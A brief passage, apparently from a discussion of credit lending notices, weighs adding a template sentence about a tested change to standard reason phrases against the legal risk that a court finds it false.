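A lender could keep standard phrases for the reasons and add a template sentence, like the one suggested earlier, about a change it had tested. This would preserve most of the comparability. But a court could find any added sentence false, which gives a cautious lender a reason to leave it out.
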